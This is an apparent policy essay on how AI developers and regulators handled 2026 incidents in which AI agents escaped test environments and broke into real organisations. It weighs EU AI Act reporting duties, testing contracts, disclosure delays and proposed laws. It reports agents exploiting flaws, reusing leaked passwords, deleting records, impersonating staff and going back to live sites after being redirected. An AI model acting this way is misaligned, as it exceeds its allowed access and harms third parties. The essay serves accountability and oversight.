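Signing is voluntary, and it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55. A developer that hasn't signed has the same legal duty but no fixed deadline for reporting, and it has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. If a Meta model attacked another company, Meta, which hasn't signed, could argue that three weeks was not an undue delay. OpenAI would find that much harder to argue because it has promised to report within five days.

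The Code cannot add to the law. A signatory that misses the five-day deadline breaks its commitment, but the Commission can fine it only for infringing the Act. The missed deadline would be evidence of undue delay, and the Commission can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The deadlines apply to the model's provider, so an outside evaluator has no duty under Article 55 when it tests someone else's model. If a laboratory like Irregular caused a breach and did not tell the provider, the five-day period for reporting would not start.

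### Does an intrusion count as a serious incident?

The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, although the Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) does not list them. The Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, also from July 2025, include serious cybersecurity breaches in that category. On that reading, the Hugging Face intrusion is clearly a serious incident.

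The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and the Commission would find it awkward to depart from them. But they do not bind developers or courts. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the Act's definition of "serious incident", and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it definitively. A developer could argue that the Commission may explain what "serious harm to property" means but may not add a fifth result to the four listed in the definition.

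The Hugging Face case is much weaker on the wording of the Act alone. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Even if the company's platform counted as critical infrastructure, the disruption was not irreversible, because Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines within three days. The company had to pay for repairs and outside specialists, which a regulator could call harm to property. But the Act does not specify whether property includes data, or how large a loss must be to count as serious.

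The fundamental rights category is more likely to apply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, so an agent that copied thousands of people's records might lead to an infringement of obligations that protect a fundamental right. But the category applies only if someone has infringed such an obligation, and an organisation can lose data without breaking data protection law.

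The main argument for including intrusions rests on the purpose of the rules. The Act's recitals name offensive cyber abilities and self-replication among the systemic risks of these models. It would be strange if providers had to assess the risk that a model might attack other companies but had no duty to report when it did. On the narrow reading, a provider would have to tell the AI Office that an agent had entered a power company's control system only if the agent then caused a serious and irreversible disruption, or one of the other three results.

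The opposing argument is that companies need to know in advance what they can be fined for. The maximum fine for breaking Article 55 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A court may hesitate to allow a penalty of that size for a category that appears only in guidelines and a voluntary code.

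Legal writers have reached different conclusions about whether the Act required the Hugging Face incident to be reported. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is one of the 60 experts on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, although members serve in a personal capacity. Hennis, writing for a company that sells training on the Act, argues that OpenAI may have filed a report that the Act did not require.

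The narrow reading follows the text more closely, and I would not be surprised if a court preferred it.

For a company that has signed the Code, reporting is still the sensible choice in a case like Hugging Face, because an unnecessary report is a small burden compared with the possible fine. The uncertainty matters more for smaller breaches that the public may never hear about, where a company's lawyers could reasonably advise that it has no duty to report.

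A developer might overlook a serious incident that involves many agents or consists of many small breaches by one model. The Commission has drafted separate guidance for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that each incident is a single event caused by a single system. That guidance does not govern Article 55, but the same assumption would cause problems under that article. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's agents reached several Australian services in separate runs. A developer that judged each run alone might find no serious incident in any of them. The Code lets signatories combine similar serious incidents in one report, but it has no rule for adding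 up minor ones.

### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this exemption puts the laboratories' tests outside the Act. If they are right, the Act may never have applied to the research model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

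A Commission official quoted by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico gave a different answer. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This is a practical place to draw the line, since developers can still run dangerous tests as long as their containment works. The line is harder to find in the Act's text, because Article 2(8) depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, and an escape does not count as doing so. The Commission would have to argue that breaking into another company is no longer "testing activity". OpenAI could reply that its agents were still working on the test when they broke in. Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad interpretation to lead to legal disputes with the companies.

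The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion probably doesn't apply here. In the Act, the phrase refers to planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI planned for its agents to stay inside.

Other parts of the Act support the Commission. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and a recital says that providers should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be long before release. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has defended the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it, and all these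 duties may apply only to models that eventually reach the market.

The Hugging Face case could fall within the Act even if the Commission's general argument fails. The remaining agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If OpenAI sold it in the EU, the exemption for activity before release no longer applied to that model. The Code also covers incidents in which a model was only indirectly involved.

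Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, and later versions that the same company develops from that run count as the same model. If OpenAI built its research model from the same run as a product on sale in Europe, the Commission could treat the two as one model. OpenAI has not published enough about the research model for outsiders to check whether it did.

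Both facts may be absent next time. A developer could run a test using only an unreleased model from a new training run. If that model attacked another company, the duty to report would depend almost entirely on the official's interpretation. Developers have reason to run their riskiest tests on such models, because they want to know what a new model can do before they sell it.

The official's answer also leaves out breaches with no effect on the EU market. The Medicare intrusion affected an Australian government server, so the AI Office might not have been entitled to a report. From such a report, it would have learned that an OpenAI model was entering government systems during ordinary research tasks.

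### What the Commission has done so far

The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, after the July intrusions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls voluntary discussions with developers its "first tool of choice". If these are not enough, it can demand information, require access to a model for its own evaluation, order a developer to reduce risks, impose fines, or have a model withdrawn from the EU market.

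A request for information comes early in this process and does not mean that the Commission suspects the recipient of breaking the law. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, under Article 91, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline, and that it can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

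The Commission sent its first requests to more than 30 companies in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about them that weekend.

Most of these requests were about copyright and training data, not breaches. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about 20 companies received questions on those subjects, and about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about security. The security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, how outside experts evaluate them, and how developers monitor them once they are on sale. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on carrying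 out outside evaluations.

On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The panel's members include Hjalmar Wijk, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen said in an interview the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had received the requests.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that article, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had judged these insufficient before sending its requests. These requests were probably the August ones, since Virkkunen described the same three security topics in speeches on 9 and 14 October. The Commission had not announced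 formal proceedings, so "investigating" is a fair description only in the everyday sense.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, this time specifically about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

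Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists about these questions in Lisbon a few days later. She said that the companies do report incidents, but that Brussels lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

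She also said that companies must always report an incident, but the Act requires them to report only serious ones. On the narrow reading of Article 55, a company can comply and still leave the Commission to learn of a breach from the press. The Commission therefore had to ask for a full count, because reports of serious incidents would never provide one.

Virkkunen told the journalists that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations could follow. By the end of November, there was no public sign that the Commission had opened formal proceedings against either company or fined anyone over a breach. Staffing may limit how fast the Commission moves. Before its powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

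Corrective orders may be more effective than fines. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. That seems plausible for a product on sale, but such an order would matter less for a research model that earns no revenue in Europe.

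### What the affected organisation can expect

The AI Act does not require a developer to notify the organisations its agent entered. A developer that reports to the AI Office has met its reporting duty under Article 55, even if the victim does not know about the intrusion. Under the Code, the initial report should identify who suffered the harm, so the AI Office would often know whom to warn. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the Office to warn them, and the GDPR does not fill this gap.

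An affected organisation also has few formal ways to complain. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the obligations of general-purpose model providers, including those in Article 55, according to Help Net Security. Companies that build systems on a developer's model can complain about that developer through a separate channel. Hugging Face could use that channel against OpenAI only if it had built a system on an OpenAI model, and a public body that only runs a website normally could not use it.

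Employees and contractors have a better route, an anonymous inbox that the AI Office runs for people who work with model providers. They can answer follow-up questions there without revealing their identity. A member of OpenAI's security team could have used it in August to tell the AI Office about the Medicare intrusion, nearly a month before Services Australia received its email.

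## Publishing an account that outsiders can check

Developers' reports to Cal OES are not made public, and reports to the AI Office generally aren't either. Everyone else learns of a breach only when somebody publishes an account. No law required the accounts that developers published in 2026, and they vary widely. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack is 37 pages long, by Forlini's count. Google confirmed three intrusions by Gemini in a few statements, after a newspaper asked.

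### One faulty test environment, four developers

The Google case began at Irregular, the Israeli firm whose test environment Claude had also used to reach the internet. Before releasing a model, developers use Irregular to find out what it could do for a hacker. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* puts the firm's staff at about 35.

Anthropic discovered the fault in July and told Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the other developers concerned before the end of the month and later confirmed that all four companies' breaches had the same origin. Anthropic went public on 30 July, OpenAI in early August, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. In OpenAI's case, the target's invented name matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site.

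Meta confirmed its case the day The Information, a technology news site, broke the story. A misconfiguration by Irregular had put one of Meta's models online during a test, and the model exploited a security flaw in another company's service. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) names the model as Muse Spark. According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and said that it had altered the other company's internal environment. Meta's statement, as quoted in both articles, mentions the exploited flaw but not the alterations, which a system's owner has to find and undo. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts, but does not appear to have published one by the end of November, nearly four months later.

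In Google's case, which involved three runs in May, Gemini was asked to retrieve information from an invented company that turned out to share its name with a real one. In one run, the model guessed a password and got into the real company's service. In the other two, it searched the web for the name, found logins belonging to other companies in public repositories, and used them. Google confirmed this on a Friday, after a *Wall Street Journal* report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. It did not say which version of Gemini was responsible, only that it was not the latest. Google said it had already told the three companies and the federal authorities, but it had not told the public before the *Journal*'s report.

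Google said it had not publicly disclosed the intrusions because they had done no harm, and that it did not regard the model as misaligned because it had stopped after identifying the systems as real (Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, a programme in which researchers look for security flaws and report them to the owner. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty invites researchers to test its systems and tells them which ones they may test, and nobody had invited Gemini to test these systems.

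Outsiders would want to test the claim that Gemini stopped by itself, because Anthropic's re-runs showed that such a stop can be partly luck. Google does not appear to have published a transcript or a re-run, so the public has only Google's account of what happened in the three runs.

Constantin argues that because the incidents share an origin, they show one supplier managing its test environment badly rather than four laboratories losing control of four models. This explains how the models got online, but not why they acted so differently once there. Gemini reportedly withdrew, Meta's model reportedly changed the system it had entered, and Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records. Only the developers, or Irregular with their consent, could publish the evidence needed to compare these actions.

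### Who should have spoken

By late July, Irregular knew that its fault had affected several customers. Only Irregular could see the whole pattern, but it confirmed each case only after the customer had gone public. On 5 August it told reporters, "There are no current open issues." That may have been true of the configuration, but the public did not learn of Gemini's three intrusions for another six weeks. Irregular presumably owed its customers confidentiality, but it could have said how many developers the fault had affected without naming them.

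The developers attributed the fault to Irregular, which has explained little. At a London conference in November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said that the isolation controls had not been set up as intended and that the company fixed the problem the same day. He must have meant the day it was discovered, because Claude's first intrusion dates from April. In August, Irregular had promised a white paper on safe testing, and Lahav published an 11,000-word post that did not address the specifics of the fault.

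Two much smaller organisations handled a similar problem better. In October, Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on Epoch AI's live website, where they tried to attack the database and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they recognised it as a copy and twice returned to the real one. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the two organisations published separate accounts on the same day in November. Trajectory's included the embarrassing detail that oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch AI's account, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, gave the victim's side, including its finding that the agents had accessed no private data.

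When both the evaluator and the victim publish accounts, anyone can compare them. Readers can't do this for the Meta and Google incidents, because the companies whose systems the models entered remain anonymous.

### What a testing contract would have to settle

Testing contracts usually cover a single engagement. The evaluator must warn the customer if, for example, a test exposes that customer's data. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion column, argues that this leaves out faults in equipment that many customers share. The column proposes that the evaluator keep a dated record of every run, showing the version of the environment, the list of targets, the model's safeguards and the network access actually in force. If the evaluator later found a serious fault, it would have to warn every customer whose runs used the faulty configuration, regardless of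 whose test revealed it. A customer could also demand a list of its affected runs.

The words "actually in force" matter most because a record of the intended settings would have shown Irregular's tests as isolated. A reliable list of runs with an open connection would have given Anthropic a better starting point than the transcripts alone and might have led it to the fourth incident sooner.

These terms protect the customer. They would have changed little in the Google case, where Irregular passed on its warning within about a week of Anthropic's discovery and the long delay came afterwards. To protect anyone else, the contract also has to settle:

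- who contacts the affected organisations, and within how many days
- who publishes an account, by when, and what the evaluator may say if the developer stays silent
- how long each side keeps its logs, and whether outside investigators may see them
- that confidentiality never prevents a warning to a victim or an authority

If Google's contract had let Irregular publish the bare facts 30 days after telling the developer, the public would have learned them about three weeks earlier. Epoch AI has proposed similar minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

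A small firm like Irregular is unlikely to insist on such terms with customers the size of Google, and it has not faced commercial pressure to do so. Its technology chief, Omer Nevo, told Globes that the company had lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. The terms would probably have to come from the developers, or from a law that applied to both sides.

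### How long companies take to go public

Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI agents, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which an agent took a harmful action its operator did not intend. By 30 October it had 59 entries, for events between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the main results:

| Measure | Result |
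|---|---|
| Median time from the agent's first action to public disclosure | 70 days |
| Incidents with the root cause fully disclosed | 24%, or about 14 of 59 |
| Incidents with the exact model and version disclosed | 12%, or about 7 of 59 |
| Core details of the agent's setup, such as its instructions and reasoning settings, not fully disclosed | 92% |

Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject, and its staff had to judge what counts as "fully" disclosed. The count also depends on how incidents are divided, since the Irregular fault could be one entry, four entries or one for each organisation breached. The ledger also covers more than the breaches described here, ranging from sandbox escapes to tampering with software that other companies rely on. Still, nobody else appears to have published a comparable count, and the gaps it shows are large enough that some disagreement over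 individual entries would not remove them.

The 70-day median almost certainly understates the true delay, because the ledger can include only public incidents. Suppose five breaches became public after 10, 40, 70, 100 and 130 days, giving a median of 70. If four more are still secret after 200 days, the median for all nine is 130, whenever those four are disclosed, if ever. Recent incidents also pull the ledger's median down. An incident from September could appear in the ledger on 30 October only if it was disclosed within 59 days, so slower cases from that month are missing.

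The median also combines the time taken to find a breach with the time taken to disclose it. Nearly all of Anthropic's delay in July came before it had identified its incidents. Google disclosed the intrusions 110 to 140 days after they happened, depending on when in May they took place, and at least seven weeks of that delay followed Irregular's warning. A company that finds an old breach and publishes it within a week can therefore look slower than one that notices a breach immediately but waits two months to publish it.

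Hal Lonas, technology chief at the identity-checking firm Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". He accepted, though, that the right delay depends on the type of incident and on how long a company needs to fix the flaw. If companies published separate dates for detection and disclosure, outsiders could judge how much of the delay the repairs could justify.

### What a useful account contains

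The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover the basic facts of the incident, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, the data and model involved, and the system's task and degree of autonomy. If governments and companies all used it, researchers could compare incidents across countries. But the framework has to fit everything from a biased recruitment tool to a car crash, and a report could include every mandatory item without giving anyone enough detail to reconstruct how an agent got out of its environment.

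*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models. The form records the version of the system, the circumstances in which the flaw appeared and the information needed to reproduce it. The paper also proposes a shared channel for sending reports to every developer the flaw might affect, since different companies' models often share weaknesses. Such a channel would have been a suitable way to report the Irregular fault.

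Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to IT Brew that companies start from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, though he admitted that the fit is imperfect. A catalogue entry describes a flaw found in every copy of a particular version of a product, but a breach by an agent depends on its instructions, tools and network as well as its model.

Combining these proposals with the gaps in the accounts of 2026 gives a reasonable minimum:

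| What to publish | What it lets outsiders check | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of intrusion, detection, attribution and notification | Whether the company was slow to notice or slow to tell | Nothing |
| Model, version and whether customers can use it | Whether a product on sale may behave the same way | Design details of an unreleased model |
| Instructions, tools, network access and missing safeguards | How far the setup encouraged the behaviour | Test answers and text that would help an attacker |
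| The agent's actions, with the number of systems and accounts it reached | Whether a claim of "no harm" fits the facts | Unrepaired flaws, passwords, personal data, names of victims who object |
| Causes, including staff decisions and missed warnings | Whether the repairs address the cause | Names of individual staff |
| How the company searched for other cases | Whether more are likely to exist | The contents of unrelated runs |
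| Repairs, and who tested them | Whether it could happen again | Details that would help someone get round them |

Companies most often leave out how they searched for other cases, and without that description, a statement that there were none means very little. Anthropic described its search, so readers can see what it might have missed. Google and Meta do not appear to have published anything similar.

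A company should say what kind of material it has withheld, why, and when it expects to release it. It can publish details of unrepaired flaws after a fix is released. For other withheld material, an outsider who has seen it can confirm that the omission does not change the conclusions, as METR and Redwood did in their statement on OpenAI's redactions.

OpenAI's omission of the prompt fails this test. Forlini explains that ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates, which a developer can use unchanged or adapt. OpenAI could at least have said which it did without giving away any test answers. It did disclose that some agents had a far larger reasoning budget than its public products allow, which helps outsiders judge whether a customer's agent might behave the same way.

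The first account will often be wrong in places, so later versions should mark what has changed. Anthropic's September assessment, for example, withdrew its July claims about what Claude had believed.

### Who checks the account

Even a complete account can be false, and readers cannot tell unless someone can compare it with the records. Arrangements for making that comparison differ mainly in how much control the company keeps.

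| | Invited investigator | Auditor | Public accident board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Auditors under the White House Accord, or under Illinois law from 2028 | US National Transportation Safety Board |
| Who sets the scope | The company, in agreement with the investigator | The company's contract with the auditor, or the statute | The board |
| Who holds the logs | The company, which decides what to show | The company, which opens the records the audit covers | The board can take charge of recorders and demand other records |
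| Who can publish | The investigator, after the company removes confidential material | Usually the company, unless a law requires publication | The board |

An invited investigator can start quickly and see a great deal if the company cooperates, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI. But the company can exclude its own conduct from the investigation, as OpenAI did, or invite no one, as Meta and Google apparently did.

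Most of the auditors are not yet in place. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory could break its promise by skipping its audit or withholding an unwelcome finding without breaking the law. Audits under the Illinois law would have legal force, but they are more than a year away.

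An audit normally checks, at set intervals, whether a company follows its own rules, so it is poorly suited to reconstructing a single breach. An auditor at Google last spring could have approved the company's own safeguards without looking at Irregular's. An auditor would be more useful examining the list of every breach the company knows about, including unpublished ones, and publicly confirming the total. By August, that list would have included Google's three intrusions.

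Aviation offers the most independent model. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States, as well as some near misses. It is separate from the regulator and decides for itself what to examine. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part because the board needs their expertise, but they don't write its conclusions, and it keeps their lawyers and insurers out. The board can issue subpoenas. It publishes the evidence in a public docket, then states a probable cause and makes recommendations that it cannot force anyone to adopt. To encourage candour, the law bars anyone from using its final report as evidence in a damages suit over the accident, although investigators' factual findings can be admissible.

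A board of this kind could have opened one investigation into Irregular and all four of its customers, and published one account instead of four partial ones. It would face problems that the NTSB does not. Unlike wreckage, transcripts can be deleted or lost in routine clean-ups, so developers would need to be under a duty to preserve them. The board would need staff who understand the models, and most such people work for the developers. It would also need help from other governments when, as here, the evaluator was in Israel, and AI has nothing comparable to aviation's treaty system for this. Speed would also be a problem, since final accident reports often take a year or more, and a developer may have replaced the model several times by then. The international aviation rules partly deal with this by calling for a preliminary report within 30 days.

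The United States has tried something similar for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts set up in 2022, examined how hackers linked to China had entered email accounts hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained a crucial key, and later told the board that the explanation was inaccurate. It did not correct the public version until about four months later, after repeated questions from the board. Readers could not have discovered the error themselves. But the board had no power to compel evidence, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. It also depended on political support, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

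Some outsiders can investigate without being invited, because agents leave traces on public websites. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found about 30,000 scans, potentially by agents, on a web security service. They linked at least some of the activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI, and found signs of agents going back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incidents then known. They also found three attempts to hack public data providers, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and published this a day before Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare intrusion. They graded their evidence by confidence and released the data, so other researchers can test the attribution.

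Engineers at Parse, a start-up, collected nearly a million shortened web links that OpenAI's agents had created during the Hugging Face attack. The engineers could see from the links that the agents had tried to search and download Hugging Face's internal messages, but not whether they had succeeded. OpenAI said the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating and that its review, including notifications, would take months, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*. Outsiders can use such evidence to show that a company's account is incomplete, but they usually need the company's logs to complete it.

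### Whether to leave disclosure to the companies

The companies' best argument against a legal duty to publish is the detailed accounts they have sometimes published voluntarily. OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face attack than any law required, and said it hoped the lessons would help other developers. Its first statement did help, by prompting Anthropic's search. A legal duty might produce worse documents, because lawyers who fear a penalty tend to disclose only what the statute demands. That fear is reasonable, since by early August a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the attack. Google's position supports a further argument, that a public report on every harmless mistake would make the serious ones harder to notice.

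Neely points out that insurers paid for ship inspections through Lloyd's Register, and later for tests of electrical goods, long before governments regulated either. He expects AI regulation to grow in the same way out of reports like Trajectory's and Epoch's, although he concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

Critics reply that the companies chose the good examples themselves. Meta and Google both spoke when journalists already had the story, and the public still doesn't know which Gemini model was involved or what Meta's investigation found. Voluntary disclosure also rewards a developer for not searching its records. Google's argument about proportion would justify a short notice for a minor breach, and a few lines giving the date, model and cause would not obscure other information.

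The critics have the stronger case on whether and when a company should publish, but the companies have a fair point about what happens when lawyers write the text. Neely's own explanation of the Trajectory case also supports the critics. He thinks each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That pressure works only when the victim knows who entered its systems and is willing to say so. The three companies that Gemini entered knew about it by September at the latest, and none of them appears to have commented publicly.

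## Proposed laws, tested against the incidents

Lawmakers and companies made at least six proposals for new rules between July and November 2026. Most would make developers report breaches to a government or pay for the damage. Only one account of one proposal mentions a duty to warn the organisation that the agent entered, which is what Services Australia most needed in August.

### What Australia's review recommends and what ministers promised

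Before the Medicare intrusion, Australia was moving away from binding AI rules. Its December 2025 national plan dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails in favour of existing laws, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The plan gave a new AI Safety Institute A$30 million but no statutory powers.

In September 2026 the government asked its own agencies to conduct a rapid review of the intrusion. One of them, Services Australia, had been slow to act on OpenAI's email. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It has not released the full report, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age.

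The main recommendation is weaker than many headlines implied. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3, which asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover at least "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Recommendation 4 asks the government to explore ways to support prompt reports of incidents and near misses. One option is to copy Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use information that companies give the national cybersecurity authorities about an attack. The government could accept both recommendations and still decide against a reporting duty.

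Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). He also announced a safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". Information Age describes a duty to notify the government "rapidly", while a Reuters report carried by CNA says "immediately", but neither word sets a specific deadline. The government expects to introduce its bill in early 2027, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*, but has not announced the size of the penalties or a starting date.

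Arab48 adds that the plan would make developers responsible for detecting incidents as well as reporting them. If the bill sets a standard for detection, it will fill a gap in American and European AI laws.

The ministers spoke of telling the government. In the Medicare case the government was also the victim, so one message would have both reported the incident and warned the victim. Hugging Face would have needed a separate warning. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, a repost of another outlet's story, says the government wants a time limit for informing "affected parties". The other accounts do not mention this, and a bill drafted mainly with Medicare in mind could easily leave it out.

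### Proposals in the United States

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, is mainly about liability. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, to operators and developers of AI agents. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

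MeriTalk's account mentions no duty to report a breach. At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, the law professor Paul Ohm said that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile power exploits them (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked for more public information about incidents, and several senators supported him (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

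Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary. Outside evaluators, registered with the department, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. The summary gives no deadline for the developers.

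The draft would also let the department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable danger, in the near future, of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds California uses to define catastrophic risk. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

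In late July, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Developers would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights.

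On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. On 18 November California published recommendations for new state legislation. Varona (2026) writes that these cover safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and the state's response to emergencies. Neither proposal is a bill, so they are not in the table below.

| | Australian review | Australian ministers | AI Agent Accountability Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
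|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a report | Misaligned behaviour, cyber incidents involving agents, possibly more | Cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour | None mentioned | "Major safety incidents" | "Certain incidents" |
| Deadline | To be decided | "Rapidly" or "immediately" | None mentioned | 72 hours for evaluators, none given for developers | None mentioned |
| Recipient | Not named | Australian government | None mentioned | Department of Commerce | Department of Homeland Security |
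| Notification of affected third parties | Not mentioned | In one account only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Protection for prompt reporters | To be explored | Expected, according to one account | Not mentioned | For whistleblowers, none mentioned for companies | Not mentioned |
| Penalty | Criminal penalties among the options | "Significant", amount not announced | Criminal and civil liability | None mentioned, though a court could halt a model | Not mentioned |
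| Effect on state law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | State attorneys general could sue | Overrides some state AI laws | Not mentioned |

The American columns are based on summaries by a law firm, a news site and a congressional office. The full texts may fill some of the gaps.

### What OpenAI would have owed

If each proposal had been law by June 2026, the natural starting points for any deadline would have been 20 July, when OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents, and 12 August, by which time its security team had the Medicare intrusion on record.

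| Proposal | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Australian review | Possibly a report in Australia, with no date fixed | A report in Australia, with no date fixed |
| Australian ministers | Possibly a report to the government on or soon after 20 July | A report to the government on or soon after 12 August |
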